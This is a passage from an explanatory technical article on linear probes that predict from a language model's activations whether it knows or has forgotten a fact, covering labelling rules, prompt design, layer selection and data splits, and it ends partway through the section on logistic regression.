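# Linear probes that test whether a language model knows or has forgotten a fact

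## What a probe for factual knowledge measures

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes a text. Researchers have used probes to detect grammar and sentiment and, more recently, to predict whether a model will get a fact right, sometimes before it has written any of its answer. A reliable early prediction would help with hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things as fluently as true ones, because a system could hold back a bad answer. These probes also bear on the theoretical question of whether a model has any knowledge about what it knows.

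*Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych, 2025) uses thousands of prompts like "The director of the movie Inception is", each built from a fact triple. A triple consists of an entity, a relation and an attribute, in this case Inception, director and Christopher Nolan. The prompt gives the entity and the relation, and the model has to supply the attribute. The prompt includes "the movie" because different entities can share a name. Michael Jordan, for example, is the name of both a computer scientist and a sportsman.

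### From prompt to prediction

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The two models that Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) examined in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens, and a rare name such as Pietro Mennea takes up four tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers.

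Almost all current language models are transformers, and each of their layers has two main parts. The attention block copies information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current one. The MLP, a small feedforward network, works on one token's vector at a time. Both parts add their output to what is already there, so that after each layer

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output.

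The residual stream is the vector that the model keeps for each token and updates at every layer. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a communication channel that all the components share. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. If "Christopher" has by far the highest logit after "is", the model will almost always write it, then repeat the process to choose the next token.

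A linear probe takes the residual stream vector at one token and layer, multiplies each number in it by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Researchers train the weights on labelled examples, in this case prompts for which they have already checked how the model ranks the correct answer. This training does not change the language model. Tamoyan and colleagues placed their probe at the last token of the prompt, the word "is", where the model has processed the entity and the relation but has not yet generated an attribute.

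Researchers keep the probe simple because a large classifier could work out the answer for itself from scattered clues, and its success would then reveal little about the model. Using a simple probe reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a standing tension between a probe that measures what the activations encode and one that learns the task on its own.

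### How a model retrieves an attribute

The information a probe can find at the word "is" depends on what the model has computed by that point. Geva and colleagues traced this computation in GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), using about 1,200 factual prompts for each model. They mostly disabled parts of the computation and measured how much worse the results became.

Retrieval begins at the entity's name, where the early layers add related information to the vector at the name's last token. Researchers observed this by treating intermediate vectors as final ones and converting them into a ranking of vocabulary tokens. For "Iron Man", a late layer of GPT-2 ranked "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Avenger" near the top. By the upper layers, close to half of the 50 highest-ranked tokens were words that Wikipedia uses in connection with the entity. Most of this related information comes from the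 early MLPs. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs in GPT-2 cut the share of related words by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

Information then moves to the last token of the prompt, and only attention can move it. Information about the relation arrives first, and information from the entity arrives some layers later. Blocking the last token's attention to the words outside the entity's name lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45%. Blocking its attention to the entity's name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%.

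In the upper layers, attention heads (the separate units of an attention block) extract the one attribute that matches the relation. They have to select it from many others, because just before this step the correct attribute ranks on average around 1,000th in the entity's vector. The attention update then brings it to the top. Geva and colleagues saw this happen in 68% of the GPT-2 prompts, so their account leaves the other 32% unexplained. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, divide the process slightly differently: early layers enrich the entity, middle layers carry that information to the last token, and upper layers read out the attribute. They found the same broad flow in the newer models LLaMA-3 and Mistral.

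Applying this to probes requires caution because Geva and colleagues looked only at prompts that the model answered correctly, whereas a probe has to distinguish successes from failures. The roles of attention and MLP layers also vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that early MLPs are important in GPT and LLaMA models, but found that the earliest attention layers contributed more in models based on Qwen. A layer that suits a probe in one family may therefore be a poor choice in another.

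### Four questions about knowledge

Studies of what models know measure at least four different things, and the word "know" covers all of them.

| Question | In the Inception example | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|
| Is the entity familiar? | Do the activations mark Inception as a name the model has met often in training? | Activations at or after the name |
| Will the model recall this fact? | Will it produce Christopher Nolan as the director? | Activations at the end of the prompt, before the answer |
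| Is a finished statement true? | Is it true that Christopher Nolan directed Inception? | Activations after the whole sentence |
| Can the model say that it does not know? | Will it decline to name the director of a film it has no information about? | The text the model writes |

A model can be familiar with an entity but recall only some facts about it. Tamoyan and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, got at least one attribute right and at least one wrong for 1,865 of the 3,669 entities in their data. A detector of familiar names gives the same result for every fact about such an entity, so it must be wrong about some of them.

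A probe can detect that a name is familiar to a model even when the model can't reliably say who the person is. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models of 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on famous, obscure and invented names. A linear probe told famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, even in the smallest model. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Brzezinka also asked each model five times who each of 42 famous athletes was. The smallest model gave five correct answers for none of them, and the largest did so for 19. The grading was harsh and counted some answers as wrong because a length limit had cut them off. Under a more lenient standard, the same two models scored 6 and 33, so knowledge of the athletes still rose steeply with model size,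 while the familiarity signal did not. Probes for whether a model's answers about the famous athletes were right or wrong performed much less consistently. The best reached an AUROC of 0.93, in the largest model, which Brzezinka treats as only suggestive.

A model can also recall something that is strongly linked to an entity but is the wrong answer. Cheang and colleagues give the example of Barack Obama and Chicago, an association that produces a correct answer about where he studied and a false one about where he was born, through much the same internal process. They conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is drawing on stored associations, and only indirectly whether the answer is true.

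Whether a model can say that it does not know is a matter of its behaviour, and one way to test it is to ask. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses one prompt that tells the model to reply "Yes" if it is sure of the answer to a question and "No" otherwise, and another that requests the answer but allows "I don't know". Brzezinka's prompts offered neither option. Of 2,520 answers about athletes, only two were refusals and one was hedged, although two thirds of the questions concerned people who were obscure or did not exist. The near-perfect familiarity signal had almost no visible effect on what the models wrote.

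### From "I know" scores to probes before the answer

Much of the current work builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic that separated two quantities. P(True) is the probability a model gives to its own proposed answer being correct, when a second prompt asks whether that answer is true or false. P(IK), for "I know", is the predicted probability that the model knows the answer, based on the question alone.

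The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and recorded how many were right. They then added a small output unit to the model and trained it to predict this result, which gave P(IK). On new trivia questions, a model with 52 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.864. P(IK) also depended on context. It was 18% for an obscure question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, and rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer. P(IK) carried over unevenly to other tasks. On LAMBADA, which tests completing passages of text, the AUROC of a model trained only on trivia dropped to 0.606.

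Training for P(IK) changed the whole model along with the new unit, although P(IK) is sometimes cited as an early probe. The result shows that a model can learn to predict its own success, but the original model's activations may not have contained that prediction in a form that a simple classifier could use.

Kadavath and colleagues also cautioned that the score might reflect how hard a question is in general. They compared two models, A and B, with the same architecture and different training data, on questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average score was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions only B got right and 0.409 on those only A got right. So part of the score is specific to the model, but the gap is only about 0.06, and general difficulty could plausibly account for much of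 the rest of the score.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, left the language model unchanged and used complete statements. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and recorded a model's activations for each. They then trained a classifier on the activations from five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B, where guessing gives 50%. OPT-6.7b was only about 54% accurate when prompted with a few worked examples to judge the same sentences, so its activations evidently held information that its answers did not express.

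Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was a small network with three hidden layers, which makes it more powerful than a linear probe. Its task was also easier in an important respect, because the sentence already contained the attribute. They point out that a model can start a sentence in a way that leads to an error before there is a complete statement to judge. After "Pluto is the smallest", few true endings remain, and GPT-4 finished the sentence with a false claim about dwarf planets. Later work disputes what such classifiers detect. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues that representations of truthfulness depend on superficial resemblance, and Cheang and colleagues argue that the classifiers detect recall rather than truth.

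Other researchers measured knowledge before the model answers. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found directions in activation space that indicate whether a model recognises an entity. Tamoyan and colleagues tested for individual facts rather than entities. They labelled each fact known or forgotten according to how highly the model ranked the correct tokens, then trained linear probes to predict the label from the model's activations at the end of the prompt.

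They call what their probes detect "factual self-awareness". The main question about this line of research is whether a successful probe shows that the model has knowledge about its own knowledge, as the name implies. A successful probe directly shows that the label is decodable, meaning that a particular classifier can recover it from the activations. The label could be decodable even if the model had no such self-knowledge, just as an engine's temperature can predict a breakdown although the engine keeps no record of its own condition. The primer by Ferrando and colleagues also stresses that even a very accurate probe establishes only a correlation and gives no evidence that the model uses the information.

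A high score at "is" for Inception might come from the film's fame, or from nearly every model getting the question right. In a late layer, it might come from the answer itself, since attention may already have written "Christopher" into the vector. Tamoyan and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know which components build or use the signal. The stronger reading holds only if the signal tracks this particular model's knowledge of this particular fact and later computation depends on that signal.

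## Labelling facts as known or forgotten

A probe learns from labelled examples, so researchers must first decide which facts the model knows. They have to base each label on how the model responds to a prompt about the fact, because training data is usually unavailable and would not settle the question anyway. Most developers of open models do not publish it. Google trained Gemma 2 2B on about 2 trillion tokens of web documents, code and scientific articles, according to *Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report by Google DeepMind's Gemma Team, but outside researchers can't search that collection for *Inception*. Even if they could, finding the film and its director in one sentence would only show that the model had a chance to learn the fact.

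### The top-k and bottom-l rule

Tamoyan and colleagues take the label from the model's ranking of its whole vocabulary. Sorting the logits at each step of an answer gives every token a rank, with rank 1 for the highest. The researchers let the model generate as many tokens as the correct answer contains and check where the correct tokens rank. For a vocabulary of V tokens, they count

known tokens = correct tokens with rank ≤ k

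forgotten tokens = correct tokens with rank > (1 − l) × V

and the larger count decides the label for the whole fact. They set k = 500 and l = 0.3. The top band is a fixed number of tokens and the bottom band a fraction of the vocabulary because only a few tokens have a high probability at any step, while a very large number have almost none.

This rule avoids comparing written answers, where a program might mark "Chris Nolan" wrong because its answer sheet has "Christopher Nolan". Longer answers are more complicated because, according to the paper, the model continues from its own output. If it begins with "Steven", the researchers look up the rank of "Nolan" after "Steven".

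The size of the bottom band depends on the size of the vocabulary. *Gemma 2* lists 256,128 entries in a table and rounds this to 256k in the text. A plain-text conversion of the tokenizer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Gemma 2 tokenizer vocabulary, as reviewable text (.spm)*, contains 256,000 tokens, and the other 128 entries are probably padding. With 256,000 tokens, the bottom band contains the 76,800 tokens ranked 179,201 to 256,000. The top 500 are 0.2% of the vocabulary. About 70% of all tokens lie between the two bands and get neither label.

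The ranks in this table are invented, and the correct answer is always "Christopher Nolan", treated as two tokens.

| Rank of "Christopher" | Rank of "Nolan" | Tokens in top 500 | Tokens in bottom 76,800 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Known |
| 400 | 400 | 2 | 0 | Known |
| 480 | 95,000 | 1 | 0 | Known |
| 190,000 | 240,000 | 0 | 2 | Forgotten |
| 210 | 201,500 | 1 | 1 | Undecided (tie) |
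| 4,200 | 61,000 | 0 | 0 | Undecided (neither band) |

When both tokens rank 400th, the fact counts as known although the model would never produce it under greedy decoding, which always picks the top-ranked token. Random sampling would rarely produce it either. Each token has a probability of at most 1 in 400, because at least 399 others are as probable, so the chance of drawing both is at most 1 in 160,000. The label "known" therefore covers everything from a certain answer to one that the model would practically never produce, though Tamoyan and colleagues describe it as the model's ability to recall the attribute.

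A token can also reach the top 500 when the model doesn't know the fact. Gemma 2's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so the year 2010 is four tokens, each with only ten possible values. When the model is predicting a year, all ten digits will very likely rank among its top 500, and the rule would label almost any release year as known. One of the four relations in each of the dataset's categories is a date. Common first names probably reach the top 500 in a similar way, since "Christopher" is a reasonable guess for the director of a film the model knows nothing about. A probe could gain accuracy on such labels just by detecting what kind of answer the prompt calls for.

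Tamoyan and colleagues tried many pairs of k and l on six models. They looked for a pair that gave similar numbers of known and forgotten facts, but also considered how far the probe's accuracy rose above its baseline, including on test data. The reported accuracy is somewhat optimistic because they chose the definition of knowledge partly for how easy it was to predict. The accuracy gains were generally larger with a high k, particularly when l was low. A fixed k also covers a different share of the vocabulary in different models. For example, 500 tokens are 1% of GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000.

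### Class counts and a probable table error

For Gemma 2 2B, the rule labelled 7,380 facts as known and 7,268 as forgotten. The paper also gives counts for Pythia 12B, the largest model tested from a family built for research on training and scale.

| Category | Gemma 2 2B: known | Gemma 2 2B: forgotten | Pythia 12B: known | Pythia 12B: forgotten | Total for each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
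| Players | 1,286 | 2,922 | 657 | 3,551 | 4,208 |
| Films | 3,602 | 1,810 | 3,602 | 1,810 | 5,412 |
| Cities | 1,017 | 541 | 574 | 984 | 1,558 |
| Songs | 1,475 | 1,995 | 538 | 2,932 | 3,470 |
| All | 7,380 | 7,268 | 5,371 | 9,277 | 14,648 |

Known and forgotten facts are evenly split for Gemma 2 2B overall, but the split varies widely by category. About two thirds of the film facts are known, compared with less than a third of the player facts. A classifier would be right 65% of the time if it ignored the activations and answered "known" for every film and city and "forgotten" for every player and song. Always giving the more common label would be right 50% of the time.

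The Pythia 12B counts probably contain an error. The film row is identical to Gemma's, although Pythia does much worse in every other category. The counts also imply 0.58 known facts for every forgotten one, but the paper reports a ratio of 0.46. The baseline accuracies in the paper's main results, 0.687 on training data and 0.674 on test data, are consistent with 0.46, whereas the table's counts would give a baseline of 0.633. Someone most likely copied the film row from the Gemma table. If that is the only mistake, about 2,850 of the 5,412 film facts should be labelled as known for Pythia 12B, and its main results are unaffected.

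The paper does not state what happens to ties and to facts in neither band. Both models have the same total number of facts in each of the four categories, even where the split between known and forgotten differs, which suggests that every fact received a label. If undecided facts had been discarded, two such different models would have lost different facts, and their totals would differ. The undecided facts may instead have gone into one class by default. If that class was "forgotten", the label would include many ordinary errors, such as a correct director ranked 4,200th. This would also help to explain why half of Gemma's facts are labelled forgotten, since an actual name should rarely rank below 70% of a vocabulary full of word fragments and foreign scripts.

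The dataset is also larger than the paper's description implies. Starting with 1,000 entities per category and using four relations would give at most 4,000 facts in each category if every prompt had one answer, but there are 5,412 for films and 4,208 for players. Some prompts may have several correct answers, as when a film has two genres. The rule could then label one genre known and the other forgotten, giving identical activations opposite labels.

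Labelling each fact separately is still justified despite these problems. In Gemma 2 2B, about half of the entities have both known and forgotten facts, so a single label for such an entity would be wrong for at least one of its facts.

### Other ways to define knowledge

Other studies define knowledge differently, and each definition gives the probe something else to predict.

| Basis of the label | When a fact counts as known | What the probe learns to predict |
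|---|---|---|
| Token ranks | More correct tokens are in the top band than in the bottom band | Whether the correct tokens rank fairly high, for whatever reason |
| One graded answer | The model's greedy answer is correct | Whether the model will get this prompt right, by recall or by luck |
| Agreement over many samples | The model is right on all or most attempts | How stable the correct answer is |
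| Ranking of candidate answers | The correct answer scores above plausible wrong ones | How well the model separates the answer from its competitors |
| Several attributes per entity | The model gets enough facts about the entity right | Whether the model knows much about the entity |

Grading one greedy answer comes closest to testing what a user would see. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why it is a weak test of knowledge. The answer can change with the wording of the question, and greedy decoding can miss the answer with the highest overall probability. Suppose a model gives "Steven" a probability of 0.40 as the first token and "Christopher" 0.35. After "Steven", it gives "Spielberg" 0.50 and "Soderbergh" 0.45, but after "Christopher", it gives "Nolan" 0.95. Greedy decoding produces "Steven Spielberg", with a total probability of 0.20, although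 "Christopher Nolan" has 0.33.

A model can also answer a question correctly by guessing. Gekhman and colleagues asked only about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a recording's label and a book's author, which are hard to guess and have one clear answer. Tamoyan and colleagues included questions about a song's language and a footballer's nationality, which a model could often get right by giving the most common answer or going by how a name sounds. A probe trained on such questions may learn which facts are easy to guess.

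Repeated attempts give a more stable label. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) introduced SliCK (Sampling-based Categorisation of Knowledge), which tests the model on each fact using many different sets of worked examples. A fact is HighlyKnown if the greedy answer is always correct and MaybeKnown if it is correct only some of the time. If the greedy answer is never correct but random sampling sometimes produces the right one, the fact is WeaklyKnown. All other facts are Unknown. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025), which studies a method that needs little compute to teach models new facts, uses a simpler version with three grades, for facts whose estimated chance of a correct answer is 1, between 0 and 1, or 0.

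The grades predict how accurately models answer after further training. Models still answered more than 95% of HighlyKnown facts correctly, and accuracy fell with each lower grade. The 2024 study also compared SliCK with a cutoff on P(True), the model's own rating of its answer. When both methods marked the same share of facts as unknown, the models later got many more of the facts that P(True) had marked unknown right, so P(True) had evidently mislabelled more facts that the models could recall.

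*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) applied SliCK with 20 prompt variations and found 46.6% of facts HighlyKnown, 32.4% MaybeKnown, 5.3% WeaklyKnown and 15.8% Unknown. For the MaybeKnown facts, a label based on one greedy answer would depend on which prompt the researchers used. A probe trained on one-prompt labels therefore has to predict some of the effects of wording. SliCK averages out these effects, but it requires many more runs of the model.

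Labels based on sampling give a fact the lowest grade when no sampled answer is correct, whether the correct answer ranked just behind the sampled ones or had no support at all. Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and used another language model to grade them. For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 answers was correct.

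Their own definition compares candidate answers. For each question they collect correct and plausible incorrect answers, give each a score, and compute

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer.

Two phrasings of the correct answer and three wrong names make six pairs. If the correct phrasing scores higher in five of them, K is 5/6, or about 0.83. K works much like an AUROC for a single question. It also handles answer types better than the top-500 rule, because it compares directors with other directors and years with other years. The result depends on the scoring method, which can be the probability of the whole answer or a classifier that reads the model's activations. Probability is the safer score for training a probe, because labels taken from the activations would make the argument partly circular.

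Ferrando and colleagues labelled entities instead of facts. They called an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded entities with exactly one correct attribute. (Tamoyan and colleagues describe the threshold as three.) Ferrando and colleagues checked answers by approximate string matching. They acknowledge that the model could guess some attributes correctly, or know an entity well but miss the few attributes they asked about. They wanted a reasonable separation of the two groups and did not need every label to be correct.

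The number of attributes also matters under this rule, because the questions cover six for each film but only three for each player. If a model had a 20% chance of guessing each attribute correctly, independently of the others, it would get two or more right for 34% of unfamiliar films but only 10% of unfamiliar players. Discarding the middle group also makes the probe's task easier, because only the clearest cases remain.

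None of these labels can distinguish a fact the model has forgotten from one it never learned, because they are all based on the model at a single point in time, when a low rank or a wrong answer looks the same in both cases. Showing that a model has forgotten facts requires testing it at two points. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* does this and reports that accuracy on HighlyKnown facts fell by about 13 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning. Tamoyan and colleagues tested only the finished Gemma 2 2B, so their 7,268 "forgotten" facts may include many that the model never knew.

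## Writing the prompts and choosing which activations to read

After labelling the facts, the researchers need a vector for each one, which depends on the wording of the prompt. If the wording correlates with the labels, a probe can score well without detecting any knowledge. Suppose the model knows 80% of the facts in 1,000 prompts that end in "director" and 30% of the facts in another 1,000 that end in "of". A classifier that has only learnt which relation each prompt is about, and so predicts "known" after "director" and "forgotten" after "of", is right 75% of the time, compared with 55% for always predicting "known".

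A linear probe easily learns this kind of shortcut. Each layer adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it, so the probe can usually recover the word many layers later.

### Four versions of one prompt

Tamoyan and colleagues started with relations from Ferrando and colleagues, but some of the answers were in awkward formats, such as city coordinates. So they switched to four relations per category with simpler answers, and tried four prompt templates.

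| Template | Prompt | Shortcut it reduces | Shortcuts that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable ending | "The player Youri Djorkaeff was born in the city of" | None | The last word can reveal the relation |
| Fixed ending | "The player Youri Djorkaeff's birth city is" | Identity of the last word | Relation words just before "is" |
| Entity at the end | "The city of birth for the player Youri Djorkaeff is" | Relation words next to the reading position | Relation words earlier in the prompt, category, fame of the name |
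| Entity at the end, balanced | Same as above | Differences in how often the model knows each relation | Category, fame of the name |

The first template ends in "the city of" because "was born in" could be followed by either a place or a year. The added words specify the type of answer, but they also make the template's last word depend on the relation.

If every prompt ends in "is", the last token starts with the same vector each time. A probe on that vector can't beat the majority baseline, so any improvement in later layers must come from information that attention has copied from other words. Some of that information concerns the relation, so a probe could still learn that the model usually knows birth cities.

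Moving the entity to the end puts the name next to "is" and the relation further back. This probably makes the relation less prominent at the reading position, though attention can still retrieve it. The disadvantage is that the probe now reads the token right after the name, where a signal that the name is familiar is likely to be strong. Because models tend to recall more about familiar entities, the probe could rely on that signal to predict whether the model knows the fact.

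The last template keeps this wording and balances the known and forgotten facts across the relations in each category. If a model knows the same share of birth cities as of nationalities, the relation no longer helps to predict the label. The categories aren't balanced, however. Gemma 2 2B knows far more of the film facts than of the player facts, and every prompt contains a word like "movie" or "player" that identifies the category. Relations that are balanced for one model may also be unbalanced for another, because a weaker model may not lose the same share of facts from each relation.

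Tamoyan and colleagues report that only the entity-last wording captured the signal consistently without interference from confounding factors, and they used its balanced version in their experiments. Templates are hard to compare because the labels come from the model's responses to the same prompts, so new wording can change both the activations and which facts count as known. After training, putting a question in front of each prompt lowered the accuracy of their Gemma 2 2B probe from 0.820 to 0.756. It would be useful to measure how much the probe improves on a classifier trained only on the category and relation, because the majority baseline is too easy to beat when those two features already predict many of the labels.

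### Reading before and after the answer

A language model processes text from left to right, so the vector at a token can only reflect that token and the ones before it. The choice of token therefore limits what a probe can detect.

The earliest useful position is the last token of the entity's name, where Ferrando and colleagues read activations. Their prompts had the form "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", with most of the relation after the name. At "Men", the model has no information about whether the prompt will be about the director or the running time, so a classifier there can only measure how well the model knows the film in general. In "The director of the movie Inception is", the relation comes first, so the vector at "Inception" could contain information about this particular fact. Two studies that both read activations at the name may therefore measure different things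 if their prompts use different word orders.

At the last token of the prompt, the model has processed both the entity and the relation. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the final layer at this token, using questions that all ended in "Answer:". To test where the probe's information came from, they replaced the input vectors of the entity's name with zeros, restored the original activations at one location at a time, and recorded how far the probe's output recovered. For a question about the religion of the politician Abdullah Ahmad Badawi, the probe relied on information that began at the name, and the locations that restored its output were almost identical to those that restored the probability of the correct answer.

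The third option is to read the activations after the model has written its answer. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) defined the exact answer tokens as those that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford". They used a language model to locate these tokens in each response, then trained linear probes at several positions. The signal was strong immediately after the prompt, weakened as the response continued, and peaked at the exact answer.

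Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *HARISSA* while developing a system that decides when a small model should spend longer on a question or pass it to a person. They read the activations at the last token of the prompt and the last token of the response. They fine-tuned the model to make both vectors more informative, but also tested the unmodified Qwen 3.5 4B, whose results are more relevant to what a model represents without such training.

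| Study | Model and task | AUROC before the answer | AUROC at or after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orgad and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct, trivia | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Orgad and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct, trivia | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Orgad and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct, mathematics | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Orgad and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct, mathematics | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Alkiek and colleagues | Qwen 3.5 4B, medical exam, thinking off | 0.594 | 0.716 |
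| Alkiek and colleagues | Qwen 3.5 4B, medical exam, thinking on | 0.572 | 0.812 |
| Alkiek and colleagues | Qwen 3.5 4B, general reasoning, thinking off | 0.735 | 0.752 |
| Alkiek and colleagues | Qwen 3.5 4B, general reasoning, thinking on | 0.828 | 0.852 |

The later position gives a higher score in every row, but the gap varies from about 0.02 to 0.24. It is large for mathematics, where a model may work out much of the solution while writing. In the medical exam, the gap doubles when the model thinks before answering. Even with thinking off, the prompt in that study calls for some reasoning before the final letter, and responses to medical questions averaged 565 tokens. The later reading therefore follows much more computation than it would for a name like "Christopher Nolan", which makes these results an imperfect guide to simple factual recall.

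Sampling also limits what a probe can predict before the answer. If a model that samples its answers gets a question right 60% of the time, the vector at the end of the prompt is the same on every attempt, so no probe can use it to predict which attempts will succeed. Alkiek and colleagues sampled answers, which may explain part of their gap. Orgad and colleagues used greedy decoding, where the prompt determines the answer, so their gap must have another cause.

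One possible cause is that the written answer itself provides evidence. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained probes at the exact answer tokens of 12 models, then blocked later tokens from attending to the question's key words. They called the probe predictions that flipped question-anchored and the rest answer-anchored. When they gave the model only its own answer, without the question, the probe's output changed substantially for the question-anchored cases but stayed about the same for the answer-anchored ones. The probe could apparently classify the answers in the answer-anchored cases without any information about the question. These cases more often involved obscure entities, and the models' answers were less accurate.

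A probe at the answer tokens can't show that a model knew in advance whether it would be right. Once "Steven Spielberg" is in the text, the model can process that name together with *Inception*, and the probe may detect that the two don't match. The model has written no part of the answer at the entity's name or at the final "is", so only these two positions can support a claim about advance knowledge.

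Even then, "in advance" only means before the model writes the answer, because the upper layers at the word "is" may already contain the attribute. This is most likely in the final layer, which Teplica and colleagues used. A successful probe in a middle layer is better evidence of a signal that comes before retrieval, although retrieval begins at different layers for different facts.

### Choosing a layer

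Researchers usually train a separate probe on each layer and report the best one. If they use the test data to pick it, the reported accuracy will be too high, because the layer that scores highest on those examples does so partly by chance.

The size of this effect depends mainly on the number of test examples. Suppose a model has 26 layers, as Gemma 2 2B does, and every probe has a true accuracy of 80%. With n independent test examples, the standard error of each measured accuracy is

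√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ n).

If a probe's true accuracy were 80% at every layer, the standard error of its measured accuracy on 100 test examples would be 4 percentage points. The best of 26 independent measurements, one per layer, would on average be about two standard errors too high, so the reported accuracy would be around 88%. With 4,400 examples, roughly 30% of the facts in Tamoyan and colleagues' dataset, the standard error would be 0.6 points and the best layer would score about 81%. The actual inflation should be smaller because neighbouring layers have similar vectors, so their errors are correlated. Tamoyan and colleagues report the peak test accuracy across layers for Gemma 2 2B, but their test set is large enough that choosing the best layer can't account for much of their result.

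The usual solution is to use a third set of examples, called a validation set. Researchers train probes on the training data, use the validation data to pick a layer, and only then score that layer on the test data. Orgad and colleagues picked a layer separately for each token position, which is fairer than using one layer throughout because the best layer at the end of the prompt may not be the best at the answer.

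Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, set aside 10,000 trivia questions for choosing a layer and used none of them in later tests. They ran three-fold cross-validation on these questions, checking every second layer in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and every fourth in larger ones. They kept the layer with the best average AUROC, which was usually between the middle and the end of the network. Alkiek and colleagues chose their layer on the medical exam task and used it for their other two tasks, so the scores on those two do not benefit from the selection.

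### Splitting the data

Tamoyan and colleagues report using 70% of their data for training and 30% for testing. The proportions matter less than whether facts about the same entity can appear on both sides. Their dataset has about four facts per entity. If each fact has an independent 70% chance of going into the training set, the chance that at least one of the other three facts about a test entity is in the training set is

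1 − 0.3³ = 0.973.

If the facts were split at random, almost every entity in the test set would also appear in the training set. This would help the probe considerably, because about half of the entities in the Gemma 2 2B data have the same label for all their facts. A probe that had learnt to label the vectors for *Inception* "known" would often be right about another fact from the film, without detecting anything that applies to films in general. A random split can also put the same vector in both training and test data if the dataset lists a film's two genres as separate facts.

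Putting each entity in only one set prevents both problems. Ferrando and colleagues put 50% of their entities in the training set, 10% in the validation set and 40% in the test set. A probe that works on this test set relies on something that carries over to new names. It may still rely on the wording, since every relation and category appears in both the training and test sets.

Researchers can test for that by holding out a relation, for example by training the probe on films' directors, genres and release dates and testing it on their countries of production. The probe then can't learn during training how often the model knows a film's country. Holding out an entire category, such as players, also keeps the probe from learning how well the model knows players in general.

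Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues went further by training on general trivia and testing on which countries cities are in, the birth years of notable people, Olympic medals and two kinds of mathematics problem. They avoided multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by guessing. A probe that still works on these different questions is unlikely to depend on the phrasing of its training prompts. Failure is harder to interpret, because the probe may have relied on a shortcut or the model may represent its chances of success differently in each domain. Training a new probe on the new domain helps separate these explanations. If the new probe also fails, that domain may have no signal a linear probe can read at the chosen layer.

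## Fitting and scoring the probe, with a worked example

Once every fact has a label and a vector, researchers can fit the probe's weights and threshold. Most use logistic regression, which adjusts the weights to predict the labels as well as possible, or the difference of means, which compares the average known vector with the average forgotten one.

### Logistic regression

Tamoyan and colleagues use logistic regression. For an activation vector x, the probe calculates the score

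f(x) = w·x + b,

where w·x is the weighted sum of the numbers in x, and b, the bias, sets the threshold. A positive score means "known". The sigmoid function σ converts the score into a probability,

p = σ(f(x)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−f(x))),

and training minimises the average binary cross-entropy. With y = 1 for a known fact and y = 0 for a forgotten one, the loss for one fact is

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

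A known fact with p = 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, but a forgotten fact with the same p adds 2.30, so confident mistakes have a large influence on the weights.

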